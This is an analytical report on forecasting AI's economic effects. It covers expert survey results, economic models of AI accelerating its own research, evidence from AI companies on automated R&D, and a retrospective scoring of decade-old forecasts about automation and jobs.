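For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI industry and policy experts, 38 forecasters with excellent records and 401 members of the public between mid-October 2025 and the end of February 2026. They asked how capable AI will become, how it will affect the American economy and which policies respondents would support in response.

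Respondents considered three scenarios for what AI will be able to do by 2030:

- **Slow:** AI is a capable assistant. It can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day.
- **Moderate:** AI can do almost all freelance programming jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can.
- **Rapid:** AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It can do years of research in months or days, and robots can work in any home or factory.

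AI counted as having an ability only if it could use it as cheaply and reliably as people do today. On average, the economists gave the moderate scenario a 47% chance and the rapid one 14%, which leaves 39% for the slow one. The AI experts were hardly more optimistic, giving moderate and rapid progress a combined 62%, compared with the economists' 61%. The programming part of the moderate scenario already looks fairly close, if GPT-6 Astra can do tasks that take a person a working week. But a week-long time horizon means the model succeeds at such tasks only about half the time, which is far less reliable than a person.

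The median respondent in every group, including the AI experts, expected annual GDP growth of 2.5%, compared with 2.0% in typical official and private medium-run forecasts. The double-digit forecasts from a few prominent people in the AI industry therefore don't represent the industry as a whole.

Under rapid progress, the median economist expected growth of 3.5% in 2050. The March 2026 version of the paper gives this figure in the main text but "around 4%" in the abstract. The two figures probably describe different groups, because the abstract refers to "experts" and the main text to economists. The version that Karger and colleagues published through the National Bureau of Economic Research has the same abstract.

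At 3.5% a year, GDP would grow by 41% in a decade, compared with 28% at 2.5%. The economists were much less sure about this scenario. Their 80% range for growth in 2050 was 1% to 7%.

They expected larger changes in work and wealth. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary of the survey, reports that they expected rapid progress to reduce the share of adults who have or want a job from 62.6% in 2025 to 59.1% in 2030 and 55% in 2050. They attributed about half of the fall by 2050, or around 10 million jobs, to AI. They also expected the richest 10% of households to own 80% of national wealth by 2050, a share last seen in 1939.

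The economists' reasons for expecting only 3.5% growth when machines can do most jobs better than people included slow adoption, an ageing population, trade wars, and the time it takes to build power plants and data centres. A few thought extreme progress might reduce GDP by causing social collapse or war. Karger and colleagues had also told respondents that the scenarios described what AI could do, and that regulation or social norms might delay its use. An economist could therefore accept the whole rapid scenario and still expect firms to take decades to respond.

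Karger and colleagues tested whether people disagreed about the economy because they disagreed about AI, as Cunningham had argued. They split the variation in the forecasts into differences between the three scenarios and differences among people considering the same scenario. Differences between scenarios accounted for only 5.2% of the variation, according to a thread quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment*. Most of the disagreement was about what highly capable AI would do to the economy.

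AI progress could still be important for growth. The scenarios stop in 2030, so a disagreement about how much AI would improve between 2030 and 2050 would be counted as a disagreement about economics. The 5.2% also reflects what respondents believe, and they could all be underestimating how much rapid progress would matter.

Still, disagreement about adoption alone can produce very different forecasts. Suppose, as in the extreme scenario, that AI could do all cognitive work and more than doubled productivity wherever people used it. By Korinek and colleagues' formula, TFP would rise by about 3% if people used it for 10% of that work and by about 18% if they used it for 60%.

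## Allowing for AI that speeds up its own progress

A steady trend is a safe basis for a forecast only if this year's gains don't change how quickly next year's arrive. AI progress may not meet this condition, because AI can help build better AI.

If the efficiency of AI software doubles every six months, it doubles 20 times in ten years and rises about a million-fold. Now suppose that the first doubling takes six months and each later one takes 5% less time than the one before. The first four doublings take 22 months instead of 24, a difference too small to find in today's data. But the doubling times never add up to more than ten years, however many there are, so on paper efficiency becomes infinite within the decade. Some limit would stop it first, but a forecast that extended the early trend would be far too low. If each doubling instead took 5% longer than the last, only 14 would fit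 in ten years, for a 16,000-fold rise.

AI could speed up its own progress through three loops:

1. AI helps researchers write better AI software. This can happen inside one company, on chips it already owns, so it could be the fastest loop.
2. AI speeds up science in general, including the design of better chips. New ideas then have to pass through laboratories, trials and factories. In most industries, ideas have also become harder to find, so steady progress has needed more and more research.
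3. AI raises output, and people spend part of the extra output on more computers. For a whole economy this is slow, but a single AI company already does it when better models bring in revenue and investors, which pay for more chips.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* assigns each feedback loop a strength, and progress keeps accelerating without outside help if the strengths add up to more than 1. For example, a software loop with a strength of 0.7 would fade by itself, but it would keep going if reinvestment loops added another 0.4. The combined loops would work more slowly than a software loop alone, because building computers takes time.

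### A simple model of the software loop

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) describes the software loop with one number, *r*, which is how many times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. The model starts when AI can do all the research and assumes that the number of chips stays fixed.

Two things happen after each doubling. The same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, but the next doubling needs more work, by a factor of 2^(1/*r*), because researchers have already found the easier improvements. The time per doubling therefore changes by a factor of

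2^(1/*r* − 1).

If *r* is 1, the two effects cancel and growth stays exponential. The table shows three rounds, starting with one team of AI researchers that needs 30 days for the first doubling.

| Round | Teams | Work needed, *r* = 0.7 | Time, *r* = 0.7 | Work needed, *r* = 1.3 | Time, *r* = 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 30 team-days | 30 days | 30 team-days | 30 days |
| 2 | 2 | 81 team-days | 40 days | 51 team-days | 26 days |
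| 3 | 4 | 217 team-days | 54 days | 87 team-days | 22 days |

The work gets harder in both cases. With *r* = 1.3, the number of teams grows faster than the difficulty, and software becomes a thousand times more efficient in about 160 days. The formula gives infinite efficiency after 203 days, so *r* would have to fall at some point. Forethought expects *r* to fall as software approaches physical limits, but sees no reason for those limits to lie just above human ability.

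Even in the slowing case, progress is fast at first. With *r* = 0.7, software becomes 32 times more efficient in the first ten months, a gain that would take two and a half years at today's pace of one doubling every six months. In the second year it improves only about fourfold. After roughly five years, today's steady trend would have produced more total progress. A forecaster who expects *r* to be below 1 should therefore allow for an early burst of progress, but not extrapolate its pace to the end of the decade.

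The 30-day start is a guess. Forethought argues that the chips used to train such a system could run the equivalent of millions of excellent researchers, and suggests that this might cut the doubling time to a month or two. But at first the AI might need thousands of seconds of computation to match one second of an expert's thought, which would make the workforce far smaller.

### Estimates of *r*

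Researchers estimate *r* from past data by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, estimates that efficiency grows by a factor of about 2.5 a year and research staff by a factor of about 2.4. On a logarithmic scale these rates are 0.92 and 0.86, so *r* is 0.92/0.86, or 1.07. At that value, each doubling would take about 4% less time than the last.

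| What the estimate covers | Central estimate of *r* | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Running AI models (Tadepalli) | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Computer vision | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| All AI software, with growing hardware (Forethought) | | 1–4 |
| All AI software, with fixed hardware (Forethought) | | 0.5–2 |

Most of the central estimates of *r* are above 1, but most of the ranges include values on both sides of it. The estimate depends heavily on how fast algorithms improve, which is disputed. With Tadepalli's figure for staff, *r* is 1.3 if efficiency triples every year, 0.55 if it grows 1.6-fold (Hans Gundlach's figure), and 2.7 if it grows tenfold (Anson Ho's). Tadepalli calculates that knowing the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether software progress can run away, while knowing all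 the other inputs would remove only 24%.

Tadepalli also thinks a single number is inadequate, because the simple model lets enough copies of a mediocre researcher replace a brilliant one. Some number of first-year students could then do the work of the researcher who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli's model therefore has two conditions. AI must become cheaper to run on the research tasks it can already do, and it must keep learning to do the remaining ones, or those tasks will limit overall progress.

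Tadepalli uses METR's time horizons to judge the second condition and finds that each doubling of the horizon would automate about 60% of the research work still left to people. At that rate, four doublings would leave under 3% of it. This seems too fast for work that depends on judgement, since it assumes that only a task's length makes it hard. When Tadepalli drew the inputs at random from plausible ranges, both conditions held in 49% of cases. Tadepalli warns that the 49% figure isn't the probability of an explosion, because it depends on how wide those ranges are.

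### Chips, training time and too many researchers

AI researchers need computing power for experiments as well as for thinking. Past software progress happened while the supply of chips was growing quickly, so it may be weak evidence of what would happen if the supply were fixed. Forethought therefore lowers its estimate of *r* from 1–4 to 0.5–2.

Forethought replies that better software also reduces the computing power experiments need, and that researchers can use small experiments to predict the results of large ones. OpenAI, for example, predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power. Gundlach and colleagues' later findings weaken this reply, because researchers who rely on small experiments could miss ideas that show their full benefit only at large scale.

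Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* examines a common formula in which extra researchers can only partly make up for a lack of chips. If researchers and chips have equal weight in it, an AI workforce *N* times today's speeds up software progress by a factor of

(½*N*^(−0.2) + ½)^(−5).

Having ten times as many researchers makes progress 2.8 times faster, and having a thousand times as many makes it 10 times faster. No number of researchers can make it more than 32 times faster. This limit would keep progress from accelerating forever, but at 30 times today's pace, ten years of improvement would still take only four months.

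The largest models also take months to train, and a new generation can't help with research until its training is done. Forethought expects this to delay an explosion rather than prevent it, because developers could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten the next training run. With a 30-fold gain, a run could take a third of the time and still have ten times the effective scale. But this works only if large gains keep coming without long training runs in between.

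Trammell (2026) also argues, in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, that doing more research in parallel may not speed up progress proportionally. A second robot factory doubles output, but a second research team adds no new idea if it writes the same paper as the first. Engineers also have to try one change to a factory before they can design the next, so no number of them could double its productivity in ten minutes. Copies of one model are also likely to share its biases and make the same mistakes.

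AI researchers should be easier to coordinate than people, because they can start with the same knowledge and share their results immediately. Trammell expects a large jump in how many can usefully work together, but not an unlimited one. What follows depends on how quickly the tools for dividing up research improve:

- If they keep pace with the growing AI workforce, the simple model still holds.
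- If they lag behind the workforce but improve faster than the technology itself, an explosion still occurs, but more slowly.
- If they improve only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without making it rise indefinitely.

Hardly anyone has studied which of these is likely. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents a fixed time to work on a problem such as the NanoGPT speedrun, then seeing when the extra agents start to duplicate each other's work.

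### What the AI companies report

Most of the direct evidence about the software loop comes from the companies that sell AI. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic estimates that its model Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Leading means Claude completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude collaborated on or led more than 90% of the work, but Anthropic found no area where Claude worked without people.

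Anthropic made these estimates from internal messages and documents, and used its own models for the rating. The figures measure who does the work rather than how fast research goes. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would be only 1.35 times as fast. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude now produces so much code that human review has become a bottleneck.

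In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can work under human direction on well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security reported that people still had to intervene in more than half of the successful agent tasks that lasted four to eight hours. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

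*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which Tom Cunningham and eight other economists and researchers published that same month, converts such reports into a rough test. On their estimates, an extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index takes about 15% more efficient algorithms. For the software loop to sustain itself, each extra point must therefore make AI research at least 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. In 2026, Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, a fourfold gain is

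4^(1/16) − 1 = 9% per point.

On this calculation, the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain itself, which would have required a productivity gain of more than ninefold. Cunningham and his co-authors think even fourfold is very likely an overestimate, because the staff were judging their own productivity. METR's survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would be only 2–4% per point.

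The 15% threshold is uncertain too, because it assumes that *r* is about 1. If *r* were 1.89, as in the estimate for language models, the threshold would fall to about 8%, and the staff's figure of 9% would just exceed it. That figure is also an average over more than a year, and the latest models probably add more per point than earlier ones.

If AI had already transformed AI research, models should be improving faster. In April 2026, Anthropic estimated that the trend on Epoch AI's index had steepened with Claude Mythos Preview by a factor of 1.9 if the change began with Claude Opus 4.5, or 4.3 if it began with Opus 4.6. The estimate therefore depended mostly on where Anthropic placed the break before one exceptional model. Progress since then doesn't show a lasting doubling of the pace. From GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the best score rose by 17 points, or about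 16 a year, compared with 14 or 15 a year since 2024. The latest report on time horizons suggests a modest acceleration, with time horizons doubling every 3.6 months instead of every 4.3.

A real acceleration might also be narrow. AI is most likely to improve quickly at work that a computer can check, such as making code run faster, and this could speed up AI research without helping much with management or medicine. Even within AI research, the gains could be limited to some tasks. For example, if AI improved only one of two programs that each take half the computing time, total efficiency could at most double, and the acceleration would then end.

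### Weak links and explosive growth

Charles Jones thinks weak links will restrain the wider economy in the same way. The earlier example of Baumol's effect assumed an elasticity of 0.5 between automated work and everything else. On that assumption, if AI becomes infinitely productive at work that accounts for a share *s* of spending, total output can rise to at most

1 / (1 − *s*)²

times its original level. Infinite productivity in a tenth of the economy would raise output by only 23%, while in nine-tenths it would raise output a hundredfold.

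In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), Jones and Christopher Tonetti build weak links into a model where machines gradually take over the production of both goods and ideas. In their model, which is based on how automation has affected the American economy in the past, growth accelerates for the next 75 years, but slowly. Output is only 4% higher in 2040 than it would be without the acceleration, and only 19% higher in 2060. The gain by 2040 amounts to about 0.3 percentage points of extra growth a year, which is within the range Cowen gave in 2023 for quite different reasons.

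The case for explosive growth assumes that few weak links remain. Suppose, with invented numbers, that machines can do every job, including building more machines, and that every $100 of machines produces $30 a year after wear and tear. If the owners reinvest half of that, the economy grows by 15% a year. If the machines also invent better technology that raises the yield to $40, growth rises to 20%.

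Each argument can be right under its own assumptions, but they differ on how long some tasks will still need people. Jones and Tonetti infer the speed of automation from past machines, each of which did a limited set of tasks. If AI learned new tasks much faster than those machines spread, their conclusion that change will be slow would no longer follow. But even if software designed a better machine overnight, someone would still have to build it, which would take time. In a forecast to 2036, this delay favours Jones's argument, unless capable robots arrive early in the decade.

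### Nordhaus's tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the economist William Nordhaus searched ordinary economic statistics for early signs of explosive growth. He defined a singularity as the point after which improvements in computing and AI make economic growth accelerate sharply.

His tests depend on whether information technology can replace other things. If it can't, its share of spending shrinks as it gets cheaper, which is Baumol's effect. If it can, people switch to it and its share rises. For example, if information technology takes half of all spending and becomes four times as productive, an elasticity of substitution of 2 raises its share to 80%. Further improvements then matter more to the whole economy.

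If a singularity is approaching, productivity growth should therefore speed up, and the owners of capital should receive a growing share of income. The capital stock should also grow faster than output, and information technology should make up more and more of that stock. Nordhaus concluded in 2021 that a singularity was not near, because most of his tests for these signs were negative. Capital's share of income and information technology's share of the capital stock had both risen, but so slowly that extending the trends put a singularity many decades away.

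Nordhaus's data end before ChatGPT's release, so they don't cover the effects of recent AI. The rush to build data centres should make the test of information technology's share look more positive. But a building boom can do that whether or not the investment pays off, so a more positive result would be weak evidence without faster productivity growth. The productivity test is still hard to pass, because AI's estimated effect on TFP by mid-2026 was too small to detect. Workers' share of income may be a better test over the next few years, since it ranges from 59% to 45% in Korinek and colleagues' scenarios for 2030.

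All these tests could also detect an acceleration late, because one that began inside AI companies would appear in national statistics only after firms had used the results. A negative test in 2027 would therefore be better evidence about growth in 2028 than about growth in 2036.

### Combining a steady case and an accelerating case

A forecaster who takes both cases seriously should work out the result of each separately and then combine the probabilities, rather than average the growth rates. Suppose the forecaster gives an 80% chance to growth of 2.5% a year and a 20% chance to growth of 12%. After ten years, the economy would be 28% larger in the first case and about three times its original size in the second, so the chance that it grows by at least half is 20%. The average growth rate of 4.4% a year would make the economy 54% larger, which happens in neither case.

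The accelerating case also has to be split, because AI research could speed up without the economy following in time. For illustration, suppose there is a 40% chance that AI progress becomes self-sustaining early enough to matter by 2036. If it does, there is a 25% chance that output per person rises by at least 50% over the decade, and if it doesn't, the chance is 3%. The combined probability is

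0.4 × 0.25 + 0.6 × 0.03 = 12%.

Someone could raise the first figure to 80% after a dramatic year in AI research and still get only 21%, because the economy has to change too.

Published forecasts are of limited help with the first figure. In a small METR study in August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8%. In May 2026, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark gave a 60% chance that an AI system able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. That is a different event, because such a system might not triple the growth rate if each improvement were harder than the last. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a report on an expert workshop, found no consensus about how much automated research would speed up progress.

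When an acceleration starts matters almost as much as how likely it is. If growth is 2.5% a year and then accelerates to 12%, the economy must grow at the faster rate for at least two of the ten years to end up 50% larger. An explosion that began in 2035 would come too late for a forecast about 2036, however large it later became.

The forecaster should also avoid counting AI's help twice. The trend since 2024 already includes some of the software loop, because researchers have used AI to write code throughout that period. The steady case assumes this help keeps progress at its present pace. The accelerating case should add only the extra speed expected from now on, not the whole fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff say they already have.

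## Learning from ten-year forecasts that have come due

Between 2013 and 2015, several groups forecast what AI and other new technologies would do by about 2025, and we can now compare those forecasts with what happened. Many forecasters greatly overestimated the number of driverless cars, while some underestimated AI by expecting that writing would not be automated.

### Pew's question about jobs

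In Pew Research Center's *AI, Robotics, and the Future of Jobs* (2014), 1,896 experts predicted whether AI and robots would displace more jobs than they created by 2025. Of these experts, 48% said yes and 52% said no. Pew warned that the sample was not representative, because it had invited experts it identified and they chose whether to take part.

Many of those who answered yes feared that large numbers of people would become unemployable. This didn't happen in the United States, where the share of people aged 25–54 with a job rose from about 77% in 2014 to about 80% in 2025.

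Pew's literal question, whether AI and robots destroyed more jobs than they created, is much harder to settle. Even if they did, total employment could have grown for other reasons, such as the recovery from the financial crisis. Nobody counts the jobs that AI and robots create, and it isn't clear what such a count should include. One respondent mentioned shop assistants who lose their jobs to internet sales, which might or might not count as automation. The journalist John Markoff complained that Pew hadn't offered the answer he believed in, that the outcome was too hard to predict.

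The experts' reasons are easier to check than their votes. Jari Arkko of Ericsson expected some of the technologies to take a long time to deploy widely, and he was right about driverless cars. Others on his side had worse reasons. A retired army colonel, for example, doubted that self-driving cars would ever be totally unmanned, but by 2025 several American cities had driverless taxis. On the other side, Jerry Michalski expected automation to take over most work except for a few "safe zones", including editing, which is now among the kinds of work that AI can help with most.

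### The World Economic Forum's tipping points

The World Economic Forum's *Deep Shift* (2015) asked 816 executives and experts, mostly from information technology, when each of 21 "tipping points" would occur. A majority expected 20 of them by 2025. The table shows how eleven of these forecasts turned out.

| Tipping point | Expected it by 2025 | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of people have unlimited free storage | 91% | About a quarter of people were still offline | Missed |
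| 10% of people wear clothes connected to the internet | 91% | Connected clothes remained a novelty, but many people wore smartwatches | Missed, unless watches count |
| A government replaces its census with big-data sources | 83% | Denmark had replaced its census with official registers in 1981 | Depends on the meaning of "big data" |
| An implantable mobile phone goes on sale | 82% | None did | Missed |
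| 90% of people have regular internet access | 79% | About 74% did, up from 43% in 2015 | Missed |
| 10% of cars on US roads are driverless | 78% | A few thousand were, out of about 290 million vehicles | Missed |
| A patient receives a 3D-printed liver | 76% | None did | Missed |
| AI performs 30% of corporate audits | 75% | Auditors used AI for parts of their work, but nobody measured its share | Can't be scored |
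| People make more trips by car sharing than in private cars | 67% | Private cars remained far ahead | Missed |
| A city of over 50,000 people has no traffic lights | 64% | Thimphu, the capital of Bhutan, had none in 2015 | Already true |
| An AI system joins a company's board | 45% | A Hong Kong investment firm had announced this in 2014 | Depends on what counts as joining |

On average, 79% of respondents expected the six clear misses. None of the eleven items was a clear success. Three had arguably happened before the survey began, including the one that respondents thought least likely. The Hong Kong firm's "director" was a program that helped to choose investments and had no legal standing, so its appointment was largely a publicity stunt. Thimphu's police officers directed traffic by hand, but the Forum had a smart city in mind. A forecaster can avoid such problems by checking whether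 the event has already happened somewhere.

The misses differ enormously in size. Internet access was forecast to rise from 43% of humanity to 90%. It rose by 31 percentage points, which is about two-thirds of the forecast increase and a large change by most standards. Driverless cars were forecast to make up 10% of American vehicles, or about 29 million cars. Waymo, the largest operator, had around 2,500 in late 2025, so the forecast was too high by a factor of roughly ten thousand.

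The percentages are shares of respondents, not probabilities. If every respondent thought an event had a 60% chance of happening by 2025, all of them might choose a date before then, and the table would show 100%. The Forum also left out people who answered "never" when it calculated the average expected year for each event, so all the averages are too early to represent the whole group's view.

### McKinsey's trillions

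McKinsey Global Institute's *Disruptive technologies*, published in 2013, estimated that uses of twelve technologies, including the mobile internet, cloud computing, renewable energy and the automation of knowledge work, could be worth between $14 trillion and $33 trillion a year in 2025. That is roughly 12–28% of what the world produced that year.

McKinsey called the estimate "neither predictive nor comprehensive", but the McKinsey Global Institute dropped this caution in an article about the same research, writing that the impact "will reach" $14–33 trillion.

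Nobody can check either version. McKinsey expected much of the value to go to consumers, and GDP misses much of that. A fair test would also need an estimate of how rich the world would have been in 2025 without the twelve technologies.

Price forecasts are much easier to check. According to Fortune (2015), three McKinsey directors predicted in their book *No Ordinary Disruption* that lithium-ion battery packs could become a third cheaper within ten years. The average price fell by more than 70%. As with solar panels, the experts underestimated how much the price would fall for a product that was already getting cheaper every year.

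### Frey and Osborne's 47%

The most famous of these forecasts came from Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University. In *The Future of Employment* (2013), they concluded that 47% of American jobs were at high risk of automation. Coelli and Borland (2019), in *Behind the headline number*, reconstructed how they arrived at this figure:

1. Experts in machine learning met at Oxford and helped to label 70 occupations according to whether computer-controlled machines could do all the tasks involved. They decided that machines could do 37 of them.
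2. Frey and Osborne chose nine job characteristics to represent what machines do badly. These covered manual work in awkward conditions, creativity, and dealing with people.
3. They fitted a statistical model that predicted the labels from the nine characteristics, then used it to give 702 occupations a probability of automation.
4. They counted everyone in an occupation with a probability of at least 70% as being at high risk.

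The result depends heavily on the experts' initial labels. They labelled 53% of their 70 occupations as automatable, and the model then gave 57% of all 702 occupations a probability of automation above one half. The experts labelled accountants and auditors as automatable, although the occupation's official task list includes interviewing staff and interpreting a company's performance. *More than programming?* (2023) reports a later survey of 300 experts in AI and robotics, who thought about 20% fewer of the same 70 occupations were at risk.

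The choice of threshold matters just as much. Coelli and Borland recalculated the share of workers at high risk and got 64% with a threshold of 50% and 31% with a threshold of 90%.

The claim was also weaker than most people remember. Frey and Osborne wrote that the jobs were "potentially automatable over some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two", as quoted in slides from Technequality, a European research project. They added that they were not estimating how many jobs machines would actually take. Even so, *Deep Shift* reported two years later that their model had "predicted" that up to 47% of jobs were highly likely to become computerised within 10–20 years.

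The survival of the jobs doesn't refute the original claim, because that claim is about what machines could do and its second decade doesn't end until 2033. Researchers have therefore tested the more modest claim that employment grew more slowly in the occupations with higher scores.

Coelli and Borland found that between 2013 and 2018, employment grew by 7.4% in the occupations Frey and Osborne had rated at high risk of automation and by 10.9% in the others, a difference that could easily be chance. The link between risk and job growth was clearer when they used the full range of scores, but it mostly disappeared once they took account of whether the work was routine, a factor economists had already been considering for years. Employment in routine office work grew by only about 1%, compared with 11–12% in other kinds of work. Personal care aides, whom Frey and Osborne had rated high-risk,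 nearly doubled in number.

A longer test gave a similar result. ITIF (2022), a technology think tank scornful of the forecast, found a correlation of 0.26 between an occupation's risk score and job losses from 2013 to 2021, which accounts for about 7% of the variation in job losses between occupations. The number of insurance underwriters, who were near the top of the risk list, rose by 16.4%.

The OECD had more success with a lower estimate of its own, that 14% of jobs were at high risk of automation. According to its report *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation?* (2021), employment between 2012 and 2019 grew by 6% in the riskier half of occupations and by 18% in the other half. Its risk scores were a fairly good guide to which occupations would grow slowly, although the occupation with the highest score, food preparation assistants, was one of the fastest growing. Countries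 with jobs at higher risk did not have slower employment growth overall. The OECD suggests that automation also raised productivity, which lowered prices and increased demand.

Michael Handel, a sociologist at the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, examined 11 occupations that seemed vulnerable to AI and robots, according to *AI Hasn't Been So Bad for Jobs*. The Department of Labor summarised his 2022 article as finding "little evidence of dramatic trends".

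All these tests end before ChatGPT could have had much effect, and Frey and Osborne's biggest mistake may have been about which jobs were safe. Slides from the Chicago Fed describe a newer measure based on how people use Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot. It ranks writing, editing, programming, sales and customer service among the occupations most open to AI. According to the slides, Frey and Osborne rated many of these as relatively safe. That criticism is fairest for writers and editors, whose risk they put below 10%, and less fair for sales, since they gave retail salespeople a 92% risk.

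Frey and Osborne's model gave higher automation risk scores to jobs that need manual dexterity, although they had named dexterity as something machines lacked. Coelli and Borland trace this mainly to the experts' original labels of which jobs could be automated. Robots still struggle with many of these jobs.

The verdict on a forecast can change, as it did for fashion models. In 2022, ITIF included modeling among the occupations that had little chance of automation and should never have been on the list of at-risk jobs. In *Generative AI and the Future of Work*, Frey and Osborne (2023) cited modeling as an early sign of what AI-generated images would do. In 2025, the clothing company Guess ran an advertisement in *Vogue* with a computer-generated model.

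Frey and Osborne still think most of the bottlenecks they identified hold. Fortune (2023) reported that they expect AI to remain limited to relatively low-stakes tasks for a while, and people to keep valuing in-person contact.

### Had automation changed by 2019?

Many of these forecasts assumed that a new kind of automation had begun. Keller Scholl and Robin Hanson tested this assumption in *Testing the Automation Revolution Hypothesis* (2020). They looked for job characteristics that could predict how automated an occupation was, using 1,505 reports on 832 American occupations from 1999 to 2019.

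The best predictors of job automation were the same from 1999 to 2019, though they should have changed if machine learning had changed which jobs machines could do. The top 25 together explained about 55% of the variation, and they made sense for old-fashioned automation. One of the strongest was whether equipment sets the pace of the work. Published measures of vulnerability to automation, together with pay and employment, explained only about 15% and added little to the 25.

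Scholl and Hanson also found that increased automation did not reduce jobs or pay in the occupations affected. They concluded that there was no sign yet of an automation revolution, and that workers might have little to fear from one.

The first conclusion is strong evidence against the view that the revolution was under way by 2019. The second is much weaker because it uses the effects of one kind of automation to predict the effects of another. A language model that drafts contracts has little in common with a machine that sets the pace of an assembly line. Repeating the study with data from 2020 to 2030 would show whether the predictors have changed.

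### Brooks's scorecard and Kokotajlo's story

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the company behind the Roomba vacuum cleaner, thought most predictions about AI were too vague and too early. On 1 January 2018, he published his own predictions about self-driving cars, AI and space travel, and promised to review them every year until 2050. Most give a year by which something will happen, a year before which it won't, or both, so readers can check whether he was too optimistic or too pessimistic.

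Brooks admits that some of his dates were too optimistic, although he meant the list to counter hype. Another date looks too pessimistic. He wrote that no major American city would have a driverless taxi service that let riders choose their pick-up and drop-off points before 2032, even within a limited area. Waymo opened such a service to everyone in San Francisco in 2024. Brooks has stressed that remote staff help the cars when they get stuck, so whether his prediction failed depends on what "driverless" means.

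Brooks also predicted that between 2023 and 2027 people would agree on the "next big thing" in AI after deep learning. He counted ChatGPT's success as meeting this prediction. The date was good, but he did not say what the new thing would do, so the prediction would have been little help to someone planning for 2023.

Brooks's method also makes predictions of slow progress look better than they should. A prediction that something won't happen before 2040 looks correct every January until then, so a scorecard with many such predictions can look impressive for years before it has really been tested. He also gives no probabilities, so a nearly certain prediction and a daring guess count equally.

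In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, Daniel Kokotajlo published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year story of AI in which each year's events follow from those of the year before. He tried to make it as realistic as he could.

The story got the general direction right. Kokotajlo expected companies to spend heavily on large models that handle both text and images, chatbots to become popular, and AI assistants to be in wide use by 2026. He also expected this to happen without faster economic growth, and growth in the United States has stayed close to its usual rate. He was too cautious about Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate. He expected AI to match human experts in 2025, but Meta's program Cicero ranked among the top 10% of players in an online league in 2022.

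His forecasts about politics have done less well. In the story, AI-driven propaganda and censorship help divide the internet into ideological territories. China's internet was largely separate already, and people could argue indefinitely about whether the rest has become more divided and whether AI is to blame.

Kokotajlo's story is hard to score fairly because it has many details and no probabilities, and readers tend to remember the details that came true. It also covered only five years, ending in 2026. He later co-wrote "AI 2027", a more dramatic sequel whose dates are still to come.

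### Amara's law

Amara's law is that people overestimate a technology's short-run effect and underestimate its long-run effect. It is named after Roy Amara, who ran the Institute for the Future, a forecasting organisation in California. The idea was around by 1965, when the computer scientist J. C. R. Licklider quoted a "modern maxim" that people overestimate what can be done in one year and underestimate what can be done in five or ten.

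Brooks illustrates the law with GPS. The American military launched the first satellites in 1978 to guide its weapons, nearly cancelled the programme several times in the 1980s, and first used the system in a war in 1991. Few people involved at the start would have guessed that civilians would one day use it to find restaurants.

The Forum's survey supports the first half of the law. *Deep Shift* predicted that three-quarters of the world would have internet access "in only a few years", but it took about ten. Connected clothes, 3D-printed organs and driverless cars have all been slower to arrive than most respondents expected. But batteries became cheap faster than the McKinsey directors predicted, and AI learned to write well within ten years of Michalski's list of work safe from automation. Forecasts can therefore underestimate change within a decade too.

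The second half of the law is harder to test with these cases, because ten years may not be the long run. It also looks truer than it is because people tend to remember technologies that succeeded, such as GPS. The Concorde flew its last passengers in 2003 and nobody has yet replaced it, so people who expected supersonic travel to become ordinary overestimated it in the long run too. In another example, from the McKinsey Global Institute's article, investors in the late 1990s backed more than 1,500 online exchanges for trade between businesses, most of which have since disappeared.

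Since the law gives no dates, its defenders can always explain a failed forecast by saying that the long run hasn't arrived. A forecaster who accepted the law would lower an estimate for 2028 and raise one for 2060, but wouldn't know which way to adjust an estimate for 2036.

### How the forecasts went wrong

The driverless-car forecast was roughly right about capability but wrong about adoption. Cars can now drive themselves through busy cities, but reaching 10% of all cars means building tens of millions more. If Waymo's fleet of 2,500 doubled every year, it would reach 29 million in about 2039. The forecasters seem to have imagined the finished product and overlooked the years it would take to manufacture the cars, get permits and gradually replace old cars. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) finds a similar gap in studies of automation, which predict what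 is technically possible without allowing for cost, regulation or public acceptance.

Some forecasters overestimated what the technology would be able to do. For example, no patient has a 3D-printed liver because nobody has made a working one for a patient, not because adoption has been slow.

Other forecasts underestimated what AI would be able to do, especially in work with language. This doesn't cancel out the error about adoption, because the two errors affect different people. A student who trusted the forecasts of 2013–2015 might have avoided lorry driving, which still employs millions of people, and trained as an editor instead.

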